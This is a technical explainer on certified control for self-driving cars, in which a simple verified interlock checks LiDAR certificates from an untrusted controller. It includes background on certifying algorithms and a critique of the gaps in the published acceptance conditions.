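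These checks can catch real faults, but a failing controller can pass all of them. Suppose the perception software misses a stationary lorry, so its list of detected objects is empty. The data still looks reasonable, because an empty list is normal on a quiet road and the planned path is smooth and within the speed limit.

Certified control uses an *end-to-end* check, which connects the sensor readings directly to the action. With the later LiDAR certificate, the main controller must supply points that cover the lane and lie beyond the stopping distance. If the lorry blocks the laser pulses, the controller cannot supply those points, even though its own list of objects is empty. The interlock rejects the certificate without having to detect the lorry or determine which part of the software failed.

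An end-to-end check takes more design work than sanity checks, which engineers can add one at a time wherever a fault seems likely. It requires a complete argument that the evidence makes the action safe. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this extra burden and recommend keeping the sanity checks as well. Each kind of action also needs its own form of evidence. Richmond's LiDAR certificate supports only the decision to keep moving forward at the same speed. A lane change would also require evidence about the neighbouring lane and the traffic approaching in it.

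## Why checking evidence is easier than producing it

An end-to-end check is useful only if the interlock can be much simpler than the software that produces the evidence. Jackson and colleagues expect that it can be, because generating a certificate is usually much harder than checking one. "Harder" can mean that a task takes more computing time, more code, or more effort to prove the code correct. Certified control depends mainly on the last of these.

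### Time, code and proof

The interlock has to finish each check within the control cycle, but it gains little from finishing sooner. Producing evidence can slow the whole computation down. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) discusses a program that tests whether a graph, a network of points joined by lines, is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program takes two to ten times as long to run when it has to justify its answers.

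A checker can need much less code than the program it checks. In LEDA, a library of graph and geometry programs, the planarity test has 900 lines and the programs that check its answers have 130. The LEDA program that pairs up as many neighbouring vertices as possible has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

Shorter programs are usually easier to verify, but line counts can mislead. Jackson and colleagues at MIT first built a LiDAR interlock that sorted the points it received. The sorting took little code, but it added Python's far from trivial built-in sorting function to the trusted base. They then required the controller to send the points already in order, which made the interlock's proof nearly trivial.

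A neural network is a more extreme case. The code that runs a trained network can be a few dozen lines of multiplication and addition, and it may finish in milliseconds. But no one can prove that the network detects pedestrians, because that task has no precise specification. The interlock does have a specification, which is a list of conditions on numbers, such as distances and the gaps between points. Certified control therefore moves the proof from the network to the interlock.

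Work on graph programs supports the idea that checkers are easier to verify. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, by Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, describes verifying implementations of complex algorithms as beyond current automatic tools. But researchers have verified several of LEDA's checkers, which are written in C, with what Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn call reasonable effort. Enough work can close this gap, and *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* reports a largely finished verification of the pairing algorithm itself. However, that algorithm has an exact definition of a right answer, which perception software lacks.

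### Checking one answer at a time

A proof that a program is correct covers every possible input. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory for a smaller task, which is to check the program's answer on the current input. Suppose that a program *P* is meant to compute a function *f*. A checker for *P* may flip coins and may run *P* on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

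- If *P* is correct on every input, the checker accepts its answer with high probability.
- If *P*'s answer on the current input is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

When the program *P* gives the right answer for the current input but has a bug elsewhere, Blum and Kannan's checker may either accept the answer or report that *P* is buggy. They judge how easy checking is mostly by running time. A checker can be as complicated as the designer likes, provided its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input.

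In George Necula's proof-carrying code, from 1997, an untrusted source sends a program with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, such as never writing outside its own memory. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Martin Rinard's credible compilation applies the same idea to compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. The compiler supplies a proof that each translation preserves the program's meaning, so nobody has to prove the whole compiler correct. Jackson and colleagues name both schemes, along with program checking, as earlier uses of the fact that checking an answer is easier than generating it.

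Certifying algorithms grew out of a bug in the LEDA library. In 1993 a researcher sent its developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the library's planarity test had declared non-planar, along with a drawing that proved it was planar. The faulty test had been in the library since 1991, and the developers needed some days to find the mistake. They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way that users can easily check.

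McConnell and colleagues define the idea with a test *W*. A certifying algorithm takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y* with a witness *w*, which is its evidence for *y*. The test has to satisfy a rule much like the safety claim for a single control cycle:

*For every x, y and w, if W(x, y, w) succeeds, y is a correct answer for x.*

For the rule to be useful, the test must also be trivial to carry out, and the rule must have a simple proof. Both requirements are informal, and McConnell and colleagues accept that whether an algorithm meets them is partly a matter of taste.

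Together they exclude two useless kinds of witness. The first is a complete record of the program's computation. A checker could replay it easily, but showing that the answer was right would still require proving the whole program correct. In the second, *W* simply tests whether *y* is correct. The rule would be obvious, but the checker would have to solve the original problem.

If the main controller sent a log of every multiplication in its neural network, the interlock could confirm the arithmetic, but that would not show whether the road is clear. An interlock that had to work out from the whole LiDAR scan whether the road is clear would be a conventional monitor.

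A record of the computation becomes a good witness if it comes with a formal proof that the program is correct. McConnell and colleagues use this to show that every deterministic program with such a proof has a certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor. They admit that the construction is impractical, and it doesn't help with perception software, for which no such proof exists.

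### A worked example

A graph is *bipartite* if it is possible to colour each vertex red or green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. Consider a graph with six vertices, A to F, and the edges A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–A and E–F. A certifying program, here called the finder, could test it as follows:

1. It colours A red and A's neighbours, B and E, green.
2. It colours their uncoloured neighbours red: C from B, and D and F from E. For each vertex, it notes which neighbour determined the colour.
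3. It examines every edge and finds that C–D joins two red vertices.
4. It traces the colours back to A, from C through B and from D through E. With the edge C–D, these paths form the cycle A–B–C–D–E–A, which has five edges.

The finder returns "not bipartite" with the cycle as the witness. Without edge C–D, step 3 would find no conflict, and the finder would return "bipartite" with the colouring.

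The checker has a simple test for each answer. For "bipartite", it confirms that every vertex has one of the two colours and that no edge joins vertices of the same colour. For "not bipartite", it confirms that every step of the cycle is an edge of the graph, that the cycle ends where it began, and that it has an odd number of steps. Such a cycle rules out any valid colouring because the colours would have to alternate along it, so after an odd number of steps the first vertex would need both colours.

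The table shows the checker's response to a correct finder and to several faulty ones.

| Graph | Answer and witness | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| With C–D | "Not bipartite": A–B–C–D–E–A | Succeeds |
| With C–D | "Bipartite": A, C, D, F red; B, E green | Fails, because C–D joins two red vertices |
| Without C–D | "Not bipartite": A–B–C–D–E–A | Fails, because C–D is not an edge |
| Without C–D | "Not bipartite": A–B–A | Fails, because two steps is an even number |
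| Without C–D | "Bipartite": A, C, D red; B, E, F green | Fails, because E–F joins two green vertices |

No other bug could get a false answer accepted, because a false answer has no valid witness for a bug or an attacker to produce. If a graph is not bipartite, any colouring the finder submits must break the rule at some edge, and the checker examines every edge. If the graph is bipartite, it has no odd cycle for the finder to submit.

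In the table's last row, the check fails because the witness is wrong, even though the answer is right. In the equivalent case, a car under certified control would brake unnecessarily.

This argument assumes the checker has its own copy of the graph. Otherwise, a faulty finder could delete the edge C–D and submit a colouring that passes. In certified control, the signatures on the sensor readings prevent the equivalent tampering.

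Every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle, so a correct finder always has a witness to submit. The argument does not rely on this theorem. A car's main controller may have no witness to submit, even when the road is clear.

### A finite witness for an empty road

One LiDAR point can be enough to show that something is in the road, but showing that nothing is there seems to require searching every position in the lane for every kind of object.

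Jackson and colleagues avoid this search by using each laser pulse to check the space it crosses. If a pulse returns from 60 metres away, nothing nearer reflected it, so the straight line from the sensor to that point is clear. Closely spaced clear lines across the lane rule out any object larger than the gaps between them.

The number of points can be small. The lane used earlier is a rectangle 3.6 metres wide and 2 metres high. If the lines cross it at most 0.3 metres apart at the stopping distance, a regular grid needs 13 columns and 8 rows, or 104 points. Any solid upright object in the lane that is both wider and taller than 0.3 metres would block at least one line. This also holds for nearer objects, because the gaps between the lines shrink towards the sensor.

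Reducing the spacing to 0.15 metres requires 375 points, in 25 columns and 15 rows, and the sensor may not be able to supply them. If the 64 beams of the Waymo roof sensor are evenly spaced, they are about 0.22 metres apart vertically at 40 metres, which is too wide for the finer grid. The controller would then have no witness for that grid, even on an empty road.

Choosing the points can be difficult, especially in snow, but the interlock's check does not depend on how the controller chose them. If the controller mistakes a pedestrian for snow and leaves out the pedestrian's points, the grid has a gap and the check fails, as in Richmond's mailbox example.

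A graph witness depends only on mathematics, whereas a LiDAR witness also depends on how light behaves. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a trailer loaded with pipes. Laser pulses could pass through the open pipes and return from beyond the trailer, making the road look clear. They consider this a limitation of perception in general and suggest requiring more points to counter it.

The group saw no comparable witness in a camera image. A pixel records the colour and brightness of light but not how far it has travelled, so no selection of pixels would convincingly show that the road is clear. The group's later camera certificate supports a different claim, about where the lane lines are.

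### Answers with no known short witness

Some problems have a known short witness for one answer but not for the other. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the vertices of one turns it into the other, and that renumbering is a witness that they are isomorphic. A checker could show that two graphs are not isomorphic by trying every renumbering, but for graphs with 20 vertices there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, renumberings to try. At a billion per second, this would take about 77 years.

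Many pairs are easier than this. For example, two graphs with different numbers of edges cannot be isomorphic. Cohen, Knopper and Murray's *Automatic Proof of Graph Nonisomorphism* describes a program that constructs proofs that two graphs are not isomorphic, in a form people or machines can read. But no known kind of witness is short for every nonisomorphic pair.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of problem limits certified control, and they point to Blum's probabilistic checks as a reply. Arora and Barak explain the coin-flipping test behind such a check in *Computational Complexity* (2007). Suppose a program reports that graphs *G* and *H* are not isomorphic. The checker flips a coin to choose one of them, renumbers its vertices at random, and has the program identify the chosen graph.

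If *G* and *H* are not isomorphic, a correct program can always tell which one was renumbered. If they are isomorphic, the renumbered graph gives no information about the coin flip, so the program can only guess, and each guess has a half chance of being right. A false claim therefore passes all 20 rounds with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million.

This reply would be hard to use in a car. The interlock would have to query the main controller repeatedly in each cycle, but in the existing design it sends no queries. The test also relies on random renumbering, which disguises the input but provably preserves the right answer. Nobody has described an equivalent for camera images or LiDAR scans that would expose a missed pedestrian.

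### Witnesses that are too long

Other witnesses are easy to check step by step but far too long to check within a control cycle. A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. If one does, that assignment is a short witness, but showing that none does may take a very long proof. Arora and Barak note that researchers do not believe every formula that no assignment makes true has a proof whose length is at most a polynomial in the formula's size.

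In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to *n* can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². For *n* = 7,824 this is possible, and a list of which group each number belongs to takes less than a kilobyte. For *n* = 7,825 it is impossible. The solver needed about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Just reading it at one gigabyte per second would take more than two days.

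The checker applies the same few rules at every step of a proof, so it stays simple even when the proof is long. It can be small enough to verify and still be far too slow for a car.

*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that, under additional assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. For a neural network, such a certificate could replace the log of its multiplications, but it would show only that the network had produced a certain output, not that the output described the road correctly.

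### Checkable proofs about neural networks

The same problem of trust arises with tools that verify neural networks. Such a tool might be used to show that no input within a given range makes a network's output exceed a limit. If the tool finds an input that does, anyone can confirm this by running the network, but if it reports that none exists, the user has to trust a complicated program. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) therefore extends Marabou, one of these tools, to supply a proof when it reports that no such input exists.

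The proof divides the problem into cases and derives a contradiction in each. For example, suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and a ReLU converts it into *y*. To show that *y* cannot exceed 1, the proof assumes that *y* > 1. If *x* is negative, *y* is 0, which contradicts the assumption. Otherwise *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1, and this also contradicts the assumption.

In a larger network, each case contains many inequalities. The proof supplies a multiplier for each one, chosen so that the multiplied inequalities add up to something impossible, such as 0 ≥ 1. Finding the cases and multipliers takes a sophisticated solver, but checking them takes only arithmetic. In tests on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, the tool almost always produced a proof, with little extra running time.

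Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) then addressed the checker itself in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could write the checker and prove properties of it in the same system. Imandra also computes with exact numbers, which avoids rounding errors.

These proofs could make claims about parts of the main controller more trustworthy, but they do not replace certificates. The proofs can be very large because the number of cases doubles with each ReLU, and they cover only properties that someone can state in numbers.

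## The LiDAR certificate and the program that checks it

The MIT group's LiDAR certificate is evidence that the car can keep driving ahead at its current speed. It consists of LiDAR points that cover the lane beyond the stopping distance. To make it, the main controller counts each point's neighbours, removes isolated points, which it treats as snow, and selects a small number of the remaining points to send to the interlock.

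### Filtering out snow

Because snowflakes return scattered points, the controller can find snow by looking for points with few neighbours. A scan of 25,000 points has about 312 million pairs, so comparing every pair would be slow. The controller first puts the points into a k-d tree, a data structure that repeatedly divides space in two. A search for one point's neighbours can then skip most of the scan.

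Richmond began with a filter called statistical outlier removal. It computes each point's average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours and removes the point if that distance is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean for the whole scan.

This filter tends to remove distant real objects, because the laser beams get farther apart with distance. A scan in Richmond's tests had just over 25,000 points in 16 rows, or about 1,600 per row, so neighbouring points in a row were roughly 0.23 degrees apart. On a wall facing the sensor, they would be 2 centimetres apart at 5 metres and 20 centimetres apart at 50 metres.

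Richmond therefore switched to dynamic radius outlier removal, which searches a wider area around distant points. In its usual form, the search radius is

*r* = *β* × *d* × *α*

where *d* is the point's distance from the sensor, *α* is the angle between successive beams in radians, and *β* is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. Since *d* × *α* is roughly the spacing of points on a surface facing the sensor, *β* sets how many spacings the search covers. The filter removes any point with fewer than *n* neighbours within this radius.

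Richmond chose *β* and *n* by trying the filter on artificial scans. In one scan, the filter missed a single snow point but preserved the outline of the obstacle. She found this way of choosing the values unsatisfying, because the filter works only if they are right. A production system would need a definition of snow that did not depend on the program, and she expected that definition to be hard to write.

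The interlock's check does not depend on the filter, so engineers can replace the filter without verifying the interlock again. For example, *DSOR* (2021) introduces a filter that ran 28% faster than dynamic radius outlier removal and had 4% higher recall (the share of snow points removed).

### Selecting the points

Most of the scan usually remains after filtering, far more than the interlock needs. Richmond's controller reduces it as follows:

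1. It discards points closer than the stopping distance.
2. It discards points outside the lane.
3. In each row, it keeps the leftmost point. Of the points within the largest allowed gap to the right, it keeps only the furthest, and it repeats this step from there until it reaches the end of the row.

If the largest allowed gap is 10 centimetres and a row has points at 0, 4, 9, 13, 18 and 22 centimetres, the controller keeps those at 0, 9, 18 and 22.

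Richmond thought that planning further ahead might sometimes reduce the number of points needed. This seems wrong within a single row, because always moving as far as the limit allows from a given starting point gets at least as far as any other choice of the same number of points.

On one recorded scan, the method reduced more than 25,000 points to about 70, and the interlock reached the same decision with either set. Richmond timed both programs on a 2017 laptop:

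| | Without the reduction | With the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | 6.969 ms | 9.646 ms |
| Interlock | 3.264 ms | 0.586 ms |
| Total | 10.233 ms | 10.232 ms |

The reduction saves almost no time overall, but it moves work from the interlock to the untrusted controller. The resulting certificate averages about 3 kilobytes uncompressed.

In their 2020 draft, Jackson and colleagues put the checking time in the tens of milliseconds, at least 17 times Richmond's figure. Neither text explains the difference, though the test car might have had a slower computer. The sensor delivers a scan about every 50 milliseconds, so a check would take about 1% of that interval by Richmond's figure but could take up much of it by the draft's.

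### The conditions for acceptance

Richmond considered laying a grid of circles or squares over the cross-section of the lane and requiring one point in each. With circles, the controller could choose points at the far edges of neighbouring circles and leave a hole larger than any one circle. These grids also require the same density in both directions, but the test car's sensor returns thousands of points in each row and has only 16 rows. The certificate therefore arranges its points in rows and sets separate limits for horizontal and vertical gaps.

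In the 2021 version by Jackson and colleagues, the certificate contains:

- the rows of points, with a stated height for each row
- the left, right, top and bottom edges of a rectangle that represents the lane's cross-section
- the stopping distance
- the largest allowed gap between neighbouring points in a row, the largest gap between rows, and the largest deviation of a point from its row's height

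Each point has three coordinates, measured forward, to the right and upward from the sensor. Because the points lie at different distances, the interlock projects them onto an upright plane at the stopping distance *D* before it measures any gaps. A point with coordinates (*f*, *r*, *u*) becomes

(*D*, *r* × *D*/*f*, *u* × *D*/*f*)

A point's projection is where its laser pulse crossed the plane on the way to the point. If the stopping distance is 10 metres, a point 40 metres ahead and 6 metres to the left projects to 1.5 metres left. Without the projection, two pulses that passed close together at 10 metres could seem far apart because they went on to hit distant objects.

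The interlock accepts the certificate if it meets six conditions:

1. *Minimum forward distance.* Every point is at least the stopping distance ahead.
2. *Deviation from row height.* Every projected point is within the allowed deviation from its row's stated height.
3. *Separation of rows.* The heights of successive rows differ by no more than the allowed gap.
4. *Horizontal density.* Successive projected points in a row are no further apart than the allowed gap.
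5. *Horizontal spread.* Each row starts at or beyond the left edge of the lane and ends at or beyond the right edge.
6. *Vertical spread.* The first row is at or above the top of the rectangle, and the last row is at or below the bottom.

Jackson and colleagues also give an informal description that lets a row stop short of the lane's edge by up to one allowed gap. Under the exact rule, each row usually needs a point just beyond each edge, so the controller cannot discard every point outside the lane.

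The interlock must also have its own values for the limits. If it used the values in the certificate, a faulty controller could get almost anything accepted by declaring that gaps of 100 metres were allowed. Richmond fixed the lane size and the minimum distance in advance. The group calculated the stopping distance for the test car's top speed, because the car could not measure its speed accurately.

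One limit the group considered for the horizontal gap was 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres. The same angle, about 0.54 degrees, gives a gap of 90 centimetres at 96 metres, their listed stopping distance for 70 miles per hour. At that distance, the limit can rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. A stricter limit would require more points and a longer check, and Richmond suggests making the limit depend on speed.

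### A certificate checked by hand

Suppose a car needs 10 metres to stop and its sensor is 2 metres above a flat road. The lane's rectangle extends 1.5 metres to each side of the sensor, and from the sensor's height down to 1.6 metres below it. The limits are 1.2 metres between points in a row, 0.8 metres between rows and 0.1 metres of deviation. These limits are far too loose for real driving, but they keep the certificate to 12 points.

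The road ends at a wall 40 metres ahead. The top row of points lies on the wall and the other two rows lie on the road. Negative positions are to the left of the sensor.

| Row height | Forward distance | Measured positions (m) | Projected positions (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 40 m | −6.4, −2.0, 2.4, 6.0 | −1.6, −0.5, 0.6, 1.5 |
| −0.8 m | 25 m | −4.0, −1.5, 1.25, 4.0 | −1.6, −0.6, 0.5, 1.6 |
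| −1.6 m | 12.5 m | −2.0, −0.75, 0.5, 1.875 | −1.6, −0.6, 0.4, 1.5 |

The heights project in the same way. For example, a point on the road 25 metres ahead is 2 metres below the sensor, and this distance becomes 2 × 10/25 = 0.8 metres on the plane. This certificate meets all six conditions.

Now a crate 1.2 metres wide and 1.2 metres tall stands in the middle of the lane, 8 metres ahead. The upper two rows pass over it, but the two middle points of the bottom row land on it. The controller misclassifies the crate as snow and sends only the other ten points.

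| Quantity | Requirement | Clear road | Crate filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest forward distance | At least 10 m | 12.5 m | 12.5 m |
| Largest deviation from row height | At most 0.1 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Largest separation of rows | At most 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| Largest gap within a row | At most 1.2 m | 1.1 m | **3.1 m** |
| Ends of the rows | −1.5 m or less, 1.5 m or more | Met | Met |
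| Top and bottom rows | 0 m or more, −1.6 m or less | Met | Met |
| Result | | Accepted | Rejected |

The controller cannot fix this certificate by choosing other points. On the plane at 10 metres, the crate's shadow is 1.2 × 10/8 = 1.5 metres wide, so the nearest clear points on either side are too far apart. Sending the points on the crate would violate the minimum distance, and leaving out the bottom row would violate the vertical spread.

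### Tests on the model car

The group tested the certificate on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a 16-row Velodyne LiDAR. Both the controller and the interlock ran as Python programs on the car.

For the first test, the researchers dropped confetti-like paper in front of the car to imitate snow, with enough clear space before the next obstacle. The controller removed the points on the paper, and the interlock accepted the certificate. For the second, they hung plastic cables in front of the car to represent fallen branches, and altered the controller so that it wrongly removed them as snow. This left a gap wider than the limit, so the interlock rejected the certificate.

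The confetti test is evidence that the interlock is tolerant, since it did not intervene when the way was clear. The cable test is evidence that it is sensitive. Jackson and colleagues swap these labels in their 2021 account, contrary to their own definitions, but Richmond applied them correctly in an earlier account.

Neither account gives error rates or the number of runs. The tests show that the interlock can make both decisions correctly, but not how often it would in real snow. *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception via physical testing and simulation* (Wang, 2020) also reports successful demonstrations in simple scenarios. MIT CSAIL's project page mentions successful tests of the LiDAR interlock in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

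Jackson and colleagues expect the interlock to accept certificates in snow if the flakes are spread fairly evenly and there is no white-out. However, heavy snow could make it reject certificates well before a white-out. The beams are 0.23 degrees apart and the largest allowed gap is 0.54 degrees, so a row can lose one point and still pass, but it fails if it loses two neighbouring points, because that leaves a gap of 0.69 degrees.

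A lane 3.6 metres wide spans about 22 points per row at 40 metres. If snow blocked each pulse independently with the illustrative 20% probability used earlier, about half of all rows would lose two neighbouring points. A certificate with three such rows would pass only about one time in nine. Real snow may behave differently, but this calculation suggests that good filtering alone does not make the interlock tolerant of snow.

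A looser limit would help, but it would also let larger obstacles go undetected. Jackson and colleagues suggest permitting a gap in one scan if it does not keep recurring in the scans that follow. This could distinguish a snowflake, which soon moves out of a beam's path, from a branch lying in the road. But the interlock would have to store earlier certificates, which would make it more complicated, and the car would have less time to brake for a real obstacle.

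### How much smaller the interlock is

The group compared the size of the interlock with that of the controller code that filters the scan and generates the certificate:

| Lines of code | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 82 | 32 |
| Controller: k-d tree library | 739 | 739 |
| Controller: NumPy, a numerical library | 1,325 | 1,325 |
| Controller: the group's own code | 167 | 98 |
| Controller total | 2,231 | 2,162 |
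| Controller total divided by interlock | 27 | 68 |

Jackson and colleagues emphasise the last ratio, describing the 2021 controller as almost 70 times the size of the interlock. But 2,064 of the controller's 2,162 lines are library code. The group's own controller code is 98 lines, about three times the interlock's 32.

Counting the libraries is reasonable, since a proof that the filter works would have to cover the library code it uses. But the libraries are general-purpose, and a neighbour search written only for this task could be much shorter. The interlock also depends on code that the group did not count, such as the Python interpreter and the operating system. The 32 lines do not check signatures either, so a complete interlock would be larger.

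The ratio is therefore a rough guide to how much verification work certified control saves. The gap would probably be larger in a real car, because its controller would use far more complex software than a basic snow filter, while the interlock's conditions could stay much the same.

Part of the reduction from 82 lines to 32 came from moving the sorting into the controller. The controller now also supplies a height for each row, so the interlock no longer has to track the highest and lowest points in each one. The controller's code shrank even though it took over the sorting, so the two counts presumably differ for other reasons too.

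The interlock checks that each row of points starts at or beyond the left edge of the lane, ends at or beyond the right edge, and has no step longer than the allowed gap. It does not need to check that the points are in order, because a row that doubles back must still cross the whole lane in such steps and so cannot skip a wider gap. If the controller sorts the points badly, the interlock may reject a good certificate, but it will not accept a row with a gap wider than allowed.

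## What an accepted LiDAR certificate proves about the road

An accepted certificate should mean that no large obstacle stands within the car's stopping distance. Jackson and colleagues argue for this in two steps. They first prove that the interlock's code accepts only certificates that meet the specification's six conditions. They then argue that any certificate meeting those conditions rules out obstacles above a certain size. The published rules leave several gaps in the second step, most of which Jackson and colleagues do not discuss.

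### The code meets the specification

The interlock stores its verdict in a variable called `result`, which starts as true. Its program loops through the certificate and sets `result` to false if any test fails. Jackson and colleagues wrote a proof of this program by hand, in a style named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. They placed statements about the program's variables between the lines of code, and each statement has to follow from the one before it and the code in between.

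The loops are the only complication, because the number of passes depends on the certificate. For each loop, the proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before and after every pass. In the loop that measures the gaps in a row, let *j* be the number of gaps measured so far. The invariant is that `result` is true exactly when all earlier tests succeeded and the first *j* gaps are within the limit. The proof then has three parts:

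1. Before the first pass, *j* is 0. The program has not measured any gaps, so the part about gaps is trivially true.
2. Each pass measures one more gap, sets `result` to false if the gap is too long, and adds 1 to *j*. If the invariant was true before the pass, it is still true afterwards.
3. The loop ends when *j* equals the number of gaps in the row, so the invariant then covers the whole row.

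For example, the bottom row of the earlier hand-checked certificate has gaps of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. After two passes, `result` reflects the first two gaps, and after the third it reflects all of them. When the program ends, the invariants together establish the full specification.

This shows that the program gives the right answer if it finishes. It always finishes, because each pass leaves one item fewer to examine.

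The proof is easy to follow because the code is so close to the specification, but it does not cover the program that ran on the model car, which was the earlier version that sorted the points itself. Jackson and colleagues consider the two versions functionally indistinguishable. The listing also could not run as printed, because it uses `&&` and `++`, which Python does not accept as operators here. For a real car, they would expect to use a language better suited to verification, such as a safe subset of C. One reason is that Python does not check data types in advance, so a malicious controller might get a certificate accepted by sending data of the wrong type.

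The proof also assumes that no step causes an error. The program projects the first point of each row before testing how far ahead it is, and the projection divides by that distance, so it fails if the distance is zero. A row without any points also causes an error. A crashed interlock cannot send a brake command, so the low-level controller would have to stop the car whenever it receives no signal from the interlock. The program could avoid both errors by checking for zero distances and empty rows first and rejecting any certificate that contains them.

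### The line segment lemma

The second step rests on a fact about points on a line. Let *x*₀ to *x*ₙ₋₁ be the positions of *n* points, and let *left* and *right* be the edges of the lane. Suppose that, for some limit *δ*:

- |*x*₀ − *left*| ≤ *δ*
- |*x*ₙ₋₁ − *right*| ≤ *δ*
- |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₊₁| ≤ *δ* for every pair of successive points

The *line segment lemma* is that every segment between *left* and *right* that is longer than *δ* contains at least one of the points. Jackson and colleagues prove it by considering where the segment begins and ends, but a proof by contradiction is shorter. Suppose a segment from *a* to *b* is longer than *δ* but contains no point. Then every point lies either left of *a* or right of *b*.

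1. The first point is at most *δ* to the right of the left edge, while *b* is more than *δ* to the right of it. The first point is therefore left of *b*, so it must be left of *a*.
2. By the same reasoning, the last point must be right of *b*.
3. Somewhere in the list, then, one point is left of *a* and the next is right of *b*. The gap between them is longer than the segment, and therefore longer than *δ*, which contradicts the third condition.

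The lemma requires the first point to be within *δ* of the left edge, but the specification lets a row start any distance to the left of that edge. This mismatch is easy to repair, because the proof by contradiction only needs the first point to be no more than *δ* to the right of the left edge. The same applies at the right edge, with the directions reversed.

Jackson and colleagues also checked the lemma with Z3, an automatic theorem prover. For each number of points from 3 to 99, their script uses Z3 to search for positions that meet the three conditions but violate the conclusion. Z3 finds none. This is stronger than testing because each search covers all possible positions. The script contains only the one-dimensional lemma and doesn't model obstacles, beams or the lane cross-section, though the paper's main text could suggest that Z3 checked the whole argument about obstacles. The limit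 of 99 points matters little, since the written proof works for any number.

### From line segments to obstacles

An obstacle has a width and a height, so the argument uses the lemma twice. Applying it to the row heights gives a row that crosses the obstacle, and applying it to the points in that row gives a point within the obstacle's width. The laser pulse for that point should have hit the obstacle and returned from less than the stopping distance. But the certificate contains no point that close, so the obstacle cannot be there.

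Jackson and colleagues conclude that an accepted certificate rules out any obstacle that is both wider than the largest allowed gap within a row and taller than the largest allowed gap between rows plus the allowed deviation. In the earlier example, the limits were 1.2 metres within a row, 0.8 metres between rows and 0.1 metres of deviation, so by their formula the certificate would rule out anything both wider than 1.2 metres and taller than 0.9 metres.

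The second figure should be 1.0 metres, because the rows above and below an obstacle can both deviate. Suppose that a certificate has these four rows:

| Stated height | Actual height of the points |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m |
| −0.4 m | −0.3 m |
| −1.2 m | −1.3 m |
| −1.6 m | −1.6 m |

No stated height is more than 0.8 metres from the next, and every point is within 0.1 metres of its stated height. The certificate can therefore be valid even though the middle two rows are actually 1.0 metres apart. A load 0.95 metres tall, overhanging from a lorry just inside the stopping distance, could fit between those rows however wide it was.

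In general, an obstacle has to be taller than the gap between rows plus twice the deviation to guarantee that a whole row of points falls within its height. Trimming one deviation from its top and one from its bottom then leaves a strip taller than the gap, so the strip contains a stated row height. Every point in that row is at most one deviation from the stated height and so lies within the obstacle's full height.

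The argument also assumes that an obstacle fills an upright rectangle. With the original 12-point certificate, a pole 5 centimetres thick and leaning at 45 degrees could cross the bottom row 0.45 metres left of centre, the middle row 0.35 metres right of it and the top row 1.15 metres right of it. The pole would miss every point, although it spans 1.6 metres both horizontally and vertically. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that inclined objects and tall, thin ones can escape detection, but their formal requirement does not exclude such objects. Richmond expected that the hardest shape to detect would be a staircase whose steps do not line up with the LiDAR rows.

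### Missing rows and untrusted limits

More seriously, the specification never requires the certificate to have as many rows of points as stated row heights. The vertical spread condition checks only the list of heights, while the other five conditions apply to the rows that are present.

A certificate could state heights of 0 and −1.6 metres and contain no rows. The heights span the lane, and the remaining conditions are trivially true because there are no rows to test. Under the published rules, the interlock would accept this certificate even if a lorry blocked the road. Signing individual points would not prevent this, because the certificate would contain no points to check.

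The controller could also hide an obstacle by leaving out some of the rows. In the earlier example, it could hide the crate by removing the bottom row of points but keeping its stated height.

This could happen by accident if a faulty snow filter removed every point while another part of the program still supplied the usual row heights. Richmond states that a certificate with no points fails the spread check in her earlier design, so the problem may have arisen when the group added row heights to the certificate.

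The fix is to reject any certificate in which the two lists differ in length or a row is empty. The proof of the code could not reveal this fault because the code and its specification omit the same condition.

Another problem is that the program Jackson and colleagues published receives its limits together with the points, although the interlock needs its own values for them. The controller can safely supply some of the values in a certificate but not others:

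| Value | Suitable source |
|---|---|
| Points | Controller, if the sensor has signed them |
| Row heights | Controller, because the interlock tests them against the points |
| Largest gaps and deviation | Fixed in the interlock, or set by speed |
| Stopping distance | Calculated by the interlock from a signed speed and an assumed deceleration |
| Lane edges | Fixed on a straight road, but separately justified on a bend |

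The lane edges are the hardest to supply. On a bend, the lane ahead is not directly in front of the car, and a rectangle in the wrong place could prove that the verge is clear instead of the lane. Jackson and colleagues treat finding the lane as a separate problem and designed their camera certificate for it.

### The covered region narrows towards the car

Every beam starts at the sensor, so the beams that pass through a rectangle at the stopping distance form a pyramid with its tip at the car. The certificate provides evidence only about the space inside this pyramid. If the lane is 3.7 metres wide and the stopping distance is 40 metres, the covered width 10 metres ahead is

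3.7 × 10/40 = 0.925 metres

which is about half the width of a car. The height shrinks in the same way. The table assumes a sensor 2 metres above a flat road and a rectangle that extends from the sensor's height down to 1.6 metres below it.

| Distance ahead | Width covered | Lowest point covered, above the road |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 3.7 m | 0.4 m |
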